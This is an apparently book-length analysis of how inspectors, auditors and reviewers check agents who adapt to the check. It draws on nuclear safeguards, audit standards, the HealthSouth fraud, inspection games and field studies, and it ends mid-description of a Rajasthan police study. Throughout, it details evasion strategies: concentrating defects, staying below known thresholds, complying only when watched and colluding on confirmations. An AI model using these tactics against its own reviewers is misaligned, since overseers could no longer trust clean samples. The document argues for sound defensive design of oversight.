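The IAEA's glossary separates the *selection probability*, the chance that the sample contains a defective item, from the *identification probability*, the chance that the measurement shows the item to be defective. Random selection guarantees only the first. Suppose a reviewer reads 259 of 1,000 documents, ten of the 1,000 are defective, and she has a 50% chance of recognizing each defective document she reads. Each defect then has about an 87% chance of getting past her, compared with 74% if she recognized every defect she read, and her chance of missing all ten rises from 5% to about 25%. She could make up for this by reading twice as many documents. But if there were only one defect, she would still have a 50% chance of missing it even if she read all 1,000.

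Her clean sample still puts an upper bound on the number of defects she can recognize, but it provides no evidence about any kind she never recognizes.

Nuclear inspectors have a partial answer, because a thief who takes less from each container has to open more of them to steal the same amount. In the manual's example, each container holds 20 kg, and a quick test detects any that has lost more than 20%. To evade the test, the thief can take at most 4 kg from each container and so needs 375 containers. A random sample of 96 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and is small enough for inspectors to use a slower, more exact measurement on each container sampled. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, extends this to several levels, with more sensitive instruments and smaller samples at each step. The method may not work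 as well for documents. An invented source with a plausible title does as much harm as an obviously fake one, so an agent who hides defects better doesn't necessarily need more of them.

### What a clean sample says about another rule

Even when all the conditions hold, random selection only stops the agent from benefiting from where it places defects within a lot. The agent can still decide how many defects to produce, and in which lots. A reviewer who reads 259 of 1,000 documents has a 95% chance of catching an agent that produces ten defects, a 78% chance if it produces five, and a 26% chance if it produces one. An agent that knows this has good reason to concentrate the harm in very few documents.

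If her sample is clean, she can rule out ten or more defects in this lot with 95% confidence. (This doesn't mean there is a 5% probability that the lot contains that many, because that probability also depends on how often the agent produces such lots.) Her conclusion covers only the lot that the agent produced while expecting this check, not what it would have produced while expecting a different one.

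Once a year, inspectors spend about 14 days at the enrichment plant taking a full inventory. Boyer and colleagues assume that an operator who enriches uranium in secret will stop while the inspectors are there, so a clean inventory gives no information about secret production on the other 351 days. In their example, the operator needs 19 of those days to make enough uranium for the IAEA to count as significant. Thirteen visits on random dates would give the inspectors about a 50% chance of arriving on one of the 19.

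The same caution applies when a supplier earns lighter checks with a clean record. If the reviewer cuts her random sample from 259 documents to 30, her chance of finding at least one of an agent's ten defects falls from 95% to 26%. She can't tell from her earlier clean samples whether the agent behaved well because the risk of discovery was higher.

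## Error and fraud in financial auditing

Company auditors look for accidental and deliberate defects in the same set of books. ISA 240, a companion to the sampling standard ISA 530, contains the international rules on deliberate defects. The new version of ISA 240, the IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, starting with 2027 for companies that report by calendar year.

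### What makes a misstatement fraud

A *misstatement* is a wrong, missing or misleading item in a company's accounts. ISA 240 attributes a misstatement to fraud if someone acted intentionally to produce it, and to error if nobody did. Fraud must also involve deception to gain "an unjust or illegal advantage", and managers, employees or outsiders can commit it.

Fraud can occur without any adaptation to the audit, but the IAASB expects many fraudsters to have the auditor in mind. It warns auditors that they are more likely to miss a material misstatement (one that matters to readers of the accounts) if it comes from fraud than from error. It adds that procedures that detect error may not detect fraud. The equivalent American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, contains almost the same warning.

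An auditor who compares the sales in the ledger with the invoices will see that a clerk typed $5,400 instead of $4,500, because the invoice still has the right figure. The same check can miss a sale that a manager invented, because the manager can also invent a matching invoice.

Some figures are estimates, such as the amount customers will never pay. The IAASB concedes that auditors have difficulty telling whether a wrong estimate comes from fraud or error. Both sets of rules therefore require auditors to compare earlier estimates with what happened. If honest estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, a company would underestimate its bad debts five years in a row only about 3% of the time. Such a pattern is suspicious, but a manager who is honest and consistently too optimistic would also produce it.

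### Concealment, collusion and override

People who commit fraud usually try to hide it. They may forge documents, lie to the auditor or leave a transaction out of the books. The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to be experts in it. It also suggests checking how goods are stacked when counting inventory, because a pile that looks solid can be hollow. An auditor may therefore select the right item and still see nothing wrong, like the reviewer who recognizes only half of the defective documents she reads.

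An auditor who doubts a document can check it with someone else, such as the customer named on an invoice. This works well if the two sources are independent. If each lie has a 30% chance of getting past her, two people who lie separately will both succeed only 9% of the time. Two people who have agreed on a story may succeed 30% of the time or more, because the second answer seems to confirm the first. The PCAOB mentions customers or suppliers who take part in the scheme and send the auditor a false confirmation.

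Managers have an additional advantage because they can *override* a company's controls. A rule that a manager must sign every large payment may stop a dishonest clerk, but not the manager. For this reason, the IAASB considers management fraud harder to detect than employee fraud, and requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk at every company, however honest its managers seem. Automated bookkeeping reduces accidental errors, but a manager may still be able to change the amounts the system posts, with little or no visible trace.

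Auditors must test journal entries, the records that move amounts into and between accounts. Their tests must include entries made at the end of the reporting period, when managers know how far they are from their targets. The PCAOB lists typical signs of a fraudulent entry, such as a round number, a seldom-used account or an author who doesn't normally make entries. The list is public, though, so a careful manager can avoid round numbers and have the usual bookkeeper make the entry.

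The amount of money involved in a fraud is a poor guide to its seriousness. Under ISA 240, even a small fraud by senior management is ordinarily material, because it casts doubt on the people who run the company's controls. An auditor who samples entries in proportion to their dollar value gives small ones a low chance of selection. This makes sense for accidental errors but can leave her with little chance of finding such a fraud.

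### The duty to be unpredictable

Paragraph 43 of ISA 240 requires auditors to include "an element of unpredictability" in the nature, timing and extent of their procedures when they respond to fraud risks. The IAASB's reason is that people inside the company who know the usual procedures may be better able to hide fraud. The requirement guards against this adaptation and would serve little purpose if the defects were the same however auditors checked for them.

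The IAASB's examples of ways to make audits less predictable include visiting unannounced, changing the timing of tests, using a different sampling method and testing accounts that the auditor would normally consider too small to matter. Auditors can also use software to search all the entries for anomalies. False entries then can't escape checking by falling outside a sample, but a manager who knows how the software identifies anomalies can still try to make them look normal.

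In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2301* directs auditors to vary their procedures unpredictably from year to year. Its examples largely overlap with the international ones and include testing items with lower amounts or "otherwise outside customary selection parameters". An auditor who normally tests invoices above $5,000 might test some for $800. *AS 2401* adds surprise cash counts and inventory checks on unexpected dates.

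Neither board requires random selection or a minimum amount of unpredictability, and the IAASB leaves the amount to the auditor's judgment. An auditor can therefore comply by using her own judgment to choose, say, a company's Kansas warehouse for a visit this year. If nobody at the company expected the visit, she sees the warehouse without special preparation, but she can't project what she finds there to the other warehouses as she could from a random sample.

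The 2025 revision mostly concerns other parts of the standard. According to the IAASB (2025), it clarifies the auditor's responsibilities, strengthens the requirements on skepticism and has auditors assess risks through a "fraud lens". It also adds a section on what to do after finding or suspecting fraud, and requires more openness about fraud in the audit reports of publicly traded companies. In the United States, the PCAOB is considering whether to revise *AS 2401*, and its staff were still developing a proposal as of November 2025.

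### HealthSouth's small entries

Staff at HealthSouth, an American healthcare company with about 1,800 facilities, exploited a checking rule they knew. In March 2003 the SEC sued the company and its founder, Richard Scrushy. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* alleged that HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. For 2001 it allegedly reported pre-tax earnings of $434 million instead of $9 million. The complaint also alleged that whenever a quarter's results fell short of Wall Street's expectations, senior accounting staff met to decide which entries to falsify.

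HealthSouth's accountants created much of the false profit by changing an estimate. Insurers pay less than a clinic's list price, so the company deducted the expected difference from its revenue. By reducing that deduction, the accountants could raise reported revenue without inventing patients, and they left few documents for the auditors to check. They then needed false assets to make the books balance, and they spread these over many facilities in different amounts because equal amounts would have looked suspicious.

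The SEC alleged that the accountants also knew the auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain dollar amount, and that they kept the false additions below it. The false entries in one staff member's accounts sometimes totaled almost $80 million a quarter, split into many small amounts.

The SEC didn't name the threshold, but Michael Vines, who had worked in the company's fixed-assets department, gave a figure at a U.S. House hearing in October 2003. He testified that the auditors paid no attention to anything under $5,000, and that his supervisor had him move expenses of between $500 and just under $5,000 into the asset accounts. These expenses were real, unlike the invented assets in the SEC's complaints. Moving them raised profits because a company deducts an expense at once but spreads the cost of an asset over several years. Vines agreed with a congressman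 that the total was more than $1 billion, which would take over 200,000 items at less than $5,000 each.

Vines had no direct contact with the auditors, so he presumably knew their threshold only from colleagues. But his account fits the SEC's allegation that staff stayed below a known limit. According to the Department of Justice, five members of the accounting staff, including four of the five in the second complaint, admitted in their guilty pleas to taking part in a conspiracy. A jury later acquitted Scrushy of the fraud.

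Random selection would have removed the protection the threshold gave. In the second complaint, the SEC said that about $1 billion, or a third, of the property and equipment on HealthSouth's books in mid-2002 was false. If an auditor had drawn ten dollars at random from that account and looked up the entry each belonged to, she would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one false entry, since (2/3)^10 is roughly 0.02. Under the threshold rule, an entry below the limit had practically no chance of being selected, however many such entries there were.

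An auditor would still have had to recognize the entry as false. When the auditors questioned an addition at one facility, the accounting staff found an invoice for a similar amount from another facility and altered it. Vines described his supervisor scanning such an invoice and changing it on her computer. If an auditor accepted forged papers nine times out of ten, checking a random dollar would expose the fraud only about 3% of the time, and she would need to check about 90 of them for a 95% chance of exposing it.

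Checking the totals might have been easier. When a congressman asked how auditors could overlook a billion dollars in new assets, Vines answered that they looked at individual costs instead of overall costs. Individually plausible entries can add up to an implausible total, and the accountants couldn't reduce the total without giving up the profit they wanted.

Diana Henze, who prepared the company's quarterly figures, became suspicious without sampling anything, because she noticed that earnings jumped after her superiors had her reopen the books for more entries. She could not recall an adjustment that lowered earnings, as honest corrections sometimes would have, and the result always matched the analysts' estimate. In 1999 she reported her suspicions to the compliance director, who ran the searches Henze suggested and found the large entries but could not access the documents behind them.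 The director passed the complaint to her own supervisor, who later told her that he had looked into it and that the case was closed.

### Do auditors think about the manager's next move?

Auditors usually put more work into accounts that are more likely to be wrong. The thesis *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that managers can exploit this by misstating the accounts that get less attention. Accounts that seem safe may then contain far more undetected misstatements than an ordinary risk assessment suggests.

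Suppose an auditor has ten hours to check two accounts, and each hour on an account adds ten percentage points to her chance of finding a misstatement there. The first account contains an accidental misstatement in 20% of audits and the second in 2%. If she spends eight hours on the first and two on the second, she finds about 16 accidental misstatements per 100 audits, compared with 11 if she spends five hours on each. But a manager who knows about the eight-and-two split can put a false entry in the second account and face a 20% risk of discovery, compared with 50% under the equal split.

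Bowlin (2011), in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk*, describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants played auditors, who divided limited resources among accounts, and others played managers, who could override the accounts. The accounts differed in their "non-strategic" risk, the risk of a misstatement that doesn't depend on anyone's response to the audit. The managers overrode the low-risk accounts more often than the high-risk ones.

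Bowlin also asked some of the auditors to predict what the managers expected them to do and how the managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. The results held whether the auditors had more or fewer resources to divide, so a tight budget can't fully explain why auditors neglected those accounts. The auditors seem to have been able to reason strategically, but they didn't do so fully until someone asked. But managers in a laboratory game can see their options unusually clearly, so the experiment is better evidence that the loophole exists than of how often real managers use it.

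The US Securities and Exchange Commission's October 2022 statement, *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, described shortcomings in auditors' work on fraud. It cautioned auditors against the bias that can result from concentrating on the risks of error.

### Cost and routine

Unpredictable checks can take time from checks that are more likely to find something, though how much time varies widely. Testing in October instead of November may take no extra time, while a surprise visit to a distant warehouse can take days. Testing a few random small items is quick, but it reliably detects only large frauds. Sampling ten random dollars would probably have been enough to detect the fraud at HealthSouth, but an account that is only 3% false takes about 100, as in the earlier example of sampling by the dollar. The case for testing a few extra items therefore depends more on deterrence,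 because a manager who used to face no risk below the threshold now faces some.

Another objection is that making audits unpredictable itself becomes a routine. *Audit plans and fraud risk* describes an experiment in which auditors received a realistic case with planted signs of fraud and considered whether to revise last year's audit plan. Some decided for themselves, and others advised a colleague. The case also prompted some auditors to revise the plan in an unconventional way. Among those who decided for themselves, auditors without this prompt kept last year's plan, while those with it followed the unconventional plan whether or not the signs of fraud called for it. The auditors who advised a colleague deliberated more.

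This result partly supports the objection. If auditors make an unusual choice only because a form requires it, they may choose a test that is unrelated to the actual fraud. But auditors should choose some checks without regard to apparent risk, since a manager can make an account look safe. The bigger problem would arise if all of a firm's auditors followed the same prompt in the same way every year, because the client would soon learn to predict the unusual tests.

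Choosing at random avoids this even if the client knows every option. If an auditor rolls a die each year to choose one of six warehouses, each has a one-in-six chance of a visit, whatever happened the year before. The protection is modest, since any particular warehouse has about a 40% chance of going five years without a visit, but the manager can't know in advance which one will be skipped.

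## Inspection as a game against an agent who responds

An auditor who visits one warehouse in six, chosen at random, still has to decide whether that is often enough. The answer depends on what the manager would gain by cheating, what he would lose if caught, and whether he expects her to keep making visits that turn up nothing. Inspection games are mathematical models of this problem. According to Avenhaus, the first serious work on them dates from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections.

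### The simplest game

For each item, an agent decides whether to violate the rules and an inspector decides whether to check, and neither knows the other's choice. An agent who complies gains and loses nothing. An agent who violates gains *g* if the inspector doesn't check and loses *L* if she does. A check costs her *c*, but prevents a loss of *D* if the agent has violated. Let *g* = 10, *L* = 90, *c* = 1 and *D* = 50.

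| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Inspector −1, agent 0 | Inspector −1, agent −90 |
| Inspector doesn't check | Inspector 0, agent 0 | Inspector −50, agent +10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never checks, the agent will violate. If the agent violates, the inspector does better to check every item, and then the agent does better to comply. Once the agent complies, the inspector gains nothing by checking, so she stops, and the agent starts violating again. The game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, but it requires both sides to randomize.

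Suppose the inspector checks with probability *p*. A violation then brings the agent 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* on average, and compliance brings him zero. If *p* is below 10% he will always violate, and if it is above 10% he never will. He is willing to mix only at exactly 10%, or in general at

*p* = *g*/(*g* + *L*).

Now suppose the agent violates with probability *q*. An unchecked item costs the inspector 50*q* on average, and a check costs her 1. She is willing to mix only if the two are equal, which makes the violation rate 2%, or in general

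*q* = *c*/*D*.

If each of the 10,000 documents in the earlier example is a separate game, the inspector reads about 1,000 and the agent corrupts about 200. She catches about 20 of those. She loses 9,000 from the other 180 and 1,000 from the checks, for a total of 10,000, or 1 per document.

The 2% could be the chance that a single agent violates on any given occasion, or the share of violators among many agents who each do the same thing every time. The inspector's response keeps the rate near 2%. If the rate rose to 3%, a check that costs 1 would prevent an average loss of 1.5, so she would check more until violations were no longer worthwhile.

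### Why the violation rate depends on the inspector's costs

The agent's violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs, and the inspection rate depends only on the agent's payoffs, because each side's probability has to keep the other side indifferent.

| Change to the example | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| Penalty rises from 90 to 190 | 5% | 2% |
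| Agent's gain rises from 10 to 30 | 25% | 2% |
| Cost of a check falls from 1 to 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Harm from a violation rises from 50 to 100 | 10% | 1% |

The higher penalty lets the inspector halve her checks but doesn't reduce violations, so the share of items with an undetected violation rises slightly, from 1.8% to 1.9%. Cheaper checks do reduce violations, although the inspector checks no more often in the new equilibrium than before.

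This contradicts the usual economics of crime, which followed Gary Becker in taking the chance of detection as given. On that assumption, harsher penalties reduce cheating. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, objected that a tax agency reacts to taxpayers just as taxpayers react to the agency. Both predictions can be right, because a higher penalty deters the agent only if the inspector doesn't respond by checking less. If she kept checking 10% of items after the penalty rose to 190, the agent would lose 10 on average from each violation, and he would stop.

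For the same reason, the defect rate an inspector observes depends on how often she checks. With the same gain and penalty, an agent violates every time when she checks 5% of items, 2% of the time in equilibrium, and never when she checks 11%. At 5%, a violation earns him 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average. If she puts last year's 2% defect rate into an acceptance sampling formula, she might wrongly conclude that she can safely halve her checks to 5%.

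Avenhaus applies the game to ticket inspections in Munich. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine, so the transport company should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is 5%. If checking one passenger costs €1.20, 2% will ride without paying, and the fines will exactly cover the cost of the checks.

In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus says that the actual rate of checks was close to the rate given by the formula. He blames the shortfall on fare dodgers who recognized the inspectors, and on inspectors who didn't take enough account of differences in when and how often people travel. But low takings can also mean that the checks are working. If the company checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and the inspectors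 would collect nothing.

### An inspector who can bind herself

Suppose the inspector commits to checking 11% of items, whatever she finds. The agent would now lose 1 on average from a violation, so he complies. For 10,000 documents, she makes 1,100 checks, 100 more than in equilibrium, but her total loss falls from 10,000 to 1,100.

But she then finds nothing. Each check costs 1 and prevents no loss, because the agent has already complied, so anyone who judges the program by its results will want to cut it. If he expects her to cut it, he will violate from the start. Graetz and colleagues describe this problem in earlier tax models, in which the IRS announces an audit policy before people file their returns. Once the returns have arrived, the policy is usually no longer worth carrying out. Taxpayers foresee this and ignore the announcement as an "empty threat". In Graetz and colleagues'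 own model, the IRS therefore decides on audits only after seeing the returns.

*Commitment* is the ability to fix a checking rule in advance and keep to it even when checking no longer seems worthwhile. A treaty or statute can provide it by taking the decision away from the inspector. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, note that inspectors in various international safeguards systems announce their procedures beforehand. They announce the rate and method of checking, but not which items they will check.

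Commitment also helps an inspector with very few visits. Suppose she has one visit to use over two nights, and the penalty is nine times the reward for a violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* gives a formula by which she should visit on the first night with probability 1/11 and otherwise save the visit for the second. If the agent violates on the first night, he gains the reward with probability 10/11 and loses nine times as much with probability 1/11, for an average gain of 1/11 of the reward. If he waits, there is a 1/11 chance that she uses her visit on the first night and he can violate uninspected on the second, so his average gain is the same. When she can commit to this schedule, he complies for as long as she has a visit left.

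### Missed violations and false alarms

So far, we have assumed that checking a defective item always reveals the defect. *Reviewer sensitivity* is the probability that a reviewer who checks a defective item recognizes the defect. The agent cares about the chance that the reviewer both checks the item and recognizes the defect. If her sensitivity is 50%, she has to check 20% of items instead of 10% to make him indifferent. Each check also averts only half as much harm on average, so the equilibrium violation rate doubles to 4%. If she recognizes fewer than 10% of violations, she can't deter him even by checking every item.

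The inspector may also accuse an agent who has complied. Avenhaus analyzes a game in which checks are free but false alarms hurt both sides. Full compliance can't be an equilibrium, because if the agent always complied, every alarm would be false and the inspector would prefer not to check. Suppose a check detects half of violations, saving her 50 each time, and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound items, costing her 20 each time. By Avenhaus's formula, the agent violates with probability 1/26, or 3.8%.

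The result changes if the inspector always checks and announces in advance how strict her test is. A stricter test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. False alarms weaken deterrence, since an agent who may be accused anyway has less to gain from complying. If the agent loses 40 from a false alarm, a test that wrongly flags 5% of sound items has to catch at least 12% of violations to deter him, compared with 10% if it never flagged a sound item. The inspector does best with the least strict test that makes complying at least as good for the agent as violating, and the agent then complies.

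Avenhaus and Okada extend this to a series of inspections. If neither side cares when a violation is detected, the inspector needs to consider only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of non-detection. These correspond to the producer's risk and the consumer's risk in acceptance sampling, but the inspector derives them from what the agent stands to gain and lose rather than using the customary 5% and 10%. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, and treats it as a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data.

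### The auditor and the manager

Fellingham and Newman applied this reasoning to company audits in 1985. Cook (1996), in *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process*, calls theirs the first model of the strategic interaction between auditor and manager during an audit. The manager puts high or low effort into the company's internal controls, and low effort makes a material error more likely. The auditor chooses whether to pay to find out how hard the manager worked. She then decides whether to *qualify* her report, that is, to warn readers that the accounts may be wrong.

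The errors in this model are accidental, and the manager never falsifies anything. But his effort affects how many errors occur, and that effort depends on what he expects the auditor to do. So the number of defects can depend on the checking rule even when the defects are accidental.

For some payoffs both sides randomize, as in the inspection game. In equilibrium, the auditor never both looks at the manager's effort every time and acts on what she sees. If she did, she could predict his response and wouldn't need to pay to observe it.

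A later model by Newman and Noel yields a prediction that could distinguish a strategic manager from a source of random errors. In the model, an auditor sees an imprecise signal of an account's true balance and accepts or rejects the manager's figure. If errors occur at a fixed rate, she should reject fewer accounts when wrongful rejections become more expensive for her. Cook reports that in Newman and Noel's game the overall rejection rate rises instead, because the manager leaves more errors uncorrected.

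There may also be no single best sample size when the agent behaves strategically. In a numerical example by Fellingham, Newman and Patterson, the auditor's best strategy is to choose at random between two sample sizes.

### Which invoices to check

In 1993 Hansen studied how a company should check its bills to customers and whether the best method resembles sampling by invoice ("physical units") or by dollar, as in monetary unit sampling. Cook describes three versions of the problem.

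If all billing errors are accidents, the company doesn't need to randomize. It checks the largest bills when errors are a percentage of the bill. If errors are unrelated to bill size, size may not consistently affect which bills it checks.

In another version, some employees may secretly reduce a customer's bill in return for a kickback. The company's best response is then to choose which bills to check at random. This can look like stratified sampling, which groups bills of similar value and gives each bill in a group the same chance of being checked.

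When dishonest employees instead grant unearned discounts, so that they steal a percentage of the bill, the company's best strategy resembles sampling by the dollar. The company never checks small bills, always checks large ones, and checks those in between with a probability proportional to their value. Dishonest employees always steal from the smallest bills, which are never checked, and from the largest, where the profit is worth getting caught for. They steal from the bills in between less often as the value rises.

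A simplified inspection game gives the same pattern. Suppose an employee grants a false 10% discount and gets half of it from the customer. If the company finds out, he keeps his share but pays a $250 penalty. On a $1,000 bill he gains $50, so a 20% chance of a check makes him indifferent. On a $2,000 bill the chance must be 40%, and above $5,000 no amount of checking deters him. If a check costs the company $5 and lets it recover the discount, checking bills below $50 isn't worth the cost. The rate of theft is *c*/*D*, the cost of a check divided by the discount, which is 5% on $1,000 bills and 2.5% on $2,000 bills.

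Hansen's company has no fixed budget for checks. It randomizes its checks because that is the cheapest way to limit theft, and it may do so even when there is only one bill to check.

The advice to ignore small bills depends on Hansen's assumption that a different employee handles each bill. One person who controls thousands of small items can steal a large amount in total, as HealthSouth's accountants showed with false entries below the auditors' threshold. To guard against this, a company would need to give small items some chance of being checked too.

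### Tests in the laboratory

Schatzberg, Fisher and Shapiro (1996), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Examination of a Model of Strategic Interaction in Auditing*, tested Fellingham and Newman's model in controlled experiments. Participants played either one round or several. Depending on the payoffs, both players made fixed choices in equilibrium or both randomized. In each case, both would have been better off cooperating than playing the equilibrium.

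The model did best at predicting the auditors' behavior in the games with a randomized equilibrium, but it failed to predict a significant proportion of what auditors and clients did, much of which was cooperation. The players' choices also varied with the number of rounds and the differences between the two sides' payoffs.

These results are evidence against using the equilibrium formulas to forecast actual violation rates, but they give little support to the view that defect rates are fixed. The clients did respond to their situation, but they were often more cooperative than the theory predicts, perhaps because people in a laboratory play for small sums and treat each other as they ordinarily would.

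An experiment by Matsumura and Tucker, which Cook also describes, found another departure from theory. In theory, the size of the audit fee should make no difference to players who are indifferent to risk and know each other's payoffs. In repeated play, a higher fee led to more sampling and the detection of a larger share of fraud in the early rounds, but to less sampling and the detection of a smaller share near the end. Cook suggests that a reputation for toughness is worth more while many rounds remain.

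### Unknown payoffs and honest agents

The equilibrium requires the players to know a lot. Taxpayers in Graetz and colleagues' model know the IRS's audit strategy, which few real taxpayers do. Fellingham and Newman acknowledged that estimating payoffs is a major problem, and that game theory makes it worse by requiring estimates of the other side's payoffs too.

This is a strong objection to the exact figures. It is weaker against the claim that violations depend on checks, because an agent can learn from experience, without calculating *g*/(*g* + *L*), that nobody opens the last 9,000 documents. An inspector who can commit to a checking rate can also allow for the uncertainty by erring toward too many checks, since she loses far more by checking too little. Suppose she checks 11% of items because she believes the agent's gain is 10, when it is really 15. She needs to check 14.3% to deter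 him, so he violates every time and she loses about 45 per item. Checking 15% from the start would have added only 0.04 per item to her inspection costs.

Many people also comply whatever the odds of an audit. Graetz and colleagues therefore divide taxpayers into "habitual compliers", who try to report correctly without weighing that risk, and "strategic noncompliers", who weigh it. They point out that habitual compliers aren't necessarily virtuous, since an employee whose wages the IRS already knows has little opportunity to cheat. Reinganum and Wilde, in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor*, also assume that a fixed share of taxpayers comply voluntarily.

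Adding honest agents to the numerical example leaves the overall violation rate at 2% unless almost all agents are honest. Suppose 80% of agents always comply and the inspector can't tell who they are. She is still indifferent between checking and not checking only when 2% of all items are violations, so the strategic 20% violate one time in ten. If the honest share falls to 60%, strategic agents violate one time in twenty, and the total is again 2%. The result changes only when fewer than 2% of agents are strategic. Checks then cost more than they save even if every strategic agent violates, so she stops checking and they all violate.

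The share of honest agents matters much more when the inspector sets the wrong inspection rate. If she cuts her checks to 5%, the violation rate rises to 20% when four-fifths of agents are honest, and to 100% when none are. She can't use the equilibrium violation rate to tell which population she faces, because it is 2% in both.

Accidental defects affect the game in a similar way. If 3% of items are defective by accident, a check averts a loss of 1.5 on average, so the inspector checks everything, which deters anyone from adding deliberate defects. If better software reduces accidents to 1%, accidents alone no longer justify checking. Deliberate defects then appear until the total reaches about 2%, and most of them go undetected because she now checks only 10% of items. Cook finds a related effect in his model of an auditor who must look for both errors and fraud. Measures that reduce the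 risk of undetected errors can increase the risk of undetected fraud.

When some agents are honest, a clean record becomes informative. Patterson, Smith and Tiras, in *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection*, model two successive audits of a manager who is dishonest with a known probability. Suppose that probability is 20%, and the first audit would catch a dishonest manager half the time. After a clean first audit, the probability that he is dishonest falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. An auditor who stays for both years works harder in the first year than one who knows she will be replaced, and less hard in the second than a newcomer would. Even so, less fraud goes undetected over the two years than when the auditor changes, so her lighter second audit needn't mean she has become too friendly with the client.

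The calculation works because a dishonest manager in this model always commits some fraud in the first year. It would fail if the manager waited until the second year, like the supplier who builds up a good record first.

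## What people do when they can predict the check

Experimenters can see every choice in a laboratory game, but field researchers need other ways to measure what people do when no inspector is around. Using satellites, undercover shoppers and samples dug out of newly built roads, they found that people adapted to almost every check, but seldom enough to cancel its whole effect. Depending on what the check didn't cover, people moved their misconduct to another day, place or kind of offense.

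### Cleaner air on every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on more than 1,200 sites that measure small particles in the air. By its own 1993 figures, daily measurement cost about $41,000 a year per site and measurement every sixth day about $21,000, so many sites measured only every sixth day. The EPA publishes the dates before each year begins, so anyone can find out which days will be measured. A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often, so this would be a good sample if pollution didn't depend on the schedule.

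*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared measured and unmeasured days using a satellite that passes over every morning. From 2001 to 2013, the air near 1,193 of these sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on measured days, which is about the usual difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap did not appear near sites that measured every day, or near sites that followed the six-day calendar for pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap disappeared afterwards because pollution rose on the days the calendar still marked for measurement and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on measured days, not postponing them.

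The gap was much larger when a county had something to lose. The EPA judges whole counties, and one that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose highway funding. When a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, the gap was over 7%. When its air had recently been clean, there was almost none. If readings on the ground fall in the same proportion as the satellite's, a county with a true average of 16 would record just under 15. (The legal test uses a three-year average, so the gap would have to last.)

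Factories don't usually see last month's readings, but local governments do. They also issue warnings that ask residents to drive less when the air is bad, and Zou found that these were 10% more likely on measured days. The extra warnings make up only about 100 of the 6,232 in the data, so they can't explain much of the gap, but they suggest that some officials considered the measurement schedule when issuing them.

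An official can also switch off the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (a 2021 working paper, published in a journal in 2026), Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for shutdowns that coincided with local air quality alerts. Governments base these alerts on their own forecasts, so they know when a bad reading is likely. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Company auditors close this loophole by counting a missing document as an error. Mu and colleagues consider filling in the missing readings from other sources, including satellite data.

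### Fish sellers who learned the schedule

Chile bans the sale of hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it breeds. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a 2015 experiment in which the government inspected street markets on schedules the researchers set. The vendors work in groups that move together from market to market during the week. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a fixed schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine, and 44 groups on days that varied at random. Another 23 groups had no inspections under the program. A vendor caught with fresh hake risked a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Mystery shoppers who didn't know which schedule applied then tried to buy hake at the stalls.

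Predictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 6 percentage points compared with uninspected groups, which could easily be chance. Unpredictable inspections reduced it by 19 points, and the difference between the two schedules was statistically significant. A vendor who knows that the inspectors come to Tuesday's market can sell hake at Friday's, and vendors did sell more at the markets and on the weekdays without visits. (This last comparison is weaker evidence, because the inspectors themselves chose which of a group's markets to visit.)

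Some vendors also began keeping the fish out of sight, while others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August. Inspectors tended to accept this excuse, though many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in the inspected groups did one or the other, compared with none in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometers from an inspected one. Vendors who hide their fish lose customers who don't see it, which probably explains why some stopped selling hake altogether.

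More frequent inspections may even have been less effective. One visit a week reduced hake sales by 16 points, while two reduced them by only 7. The difference could easily be due to chance, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak offer a plausible explanation. Each visit makes a vendor expect more visits, but it also shows the vendor what inspectors overlook. Suppose inspectors come on 20% of days and fine everyone who sells hake. If they double their visits, but vendors learn to avoid 70% of the fines, the daily risk of a fine drops from 20% to 12%. In the simple inspection game, reviewer sensitivity is fixed, but here it falls as the agent sees more checks. In the researchers' simulations, frequent visits work better in the long run, when vendors have little left to learn.

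### Drunk drivers and the other road

The police in the Indian state of Rajasthan rarely checked for drunk driving before 2010. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned 223 police stations to one of three policies. Some stations always set up their checkpoints at the best spot for catching drunk drivers, on the best day of the week. Others rotated among the three best spots on random days. The rest ran no campaign.

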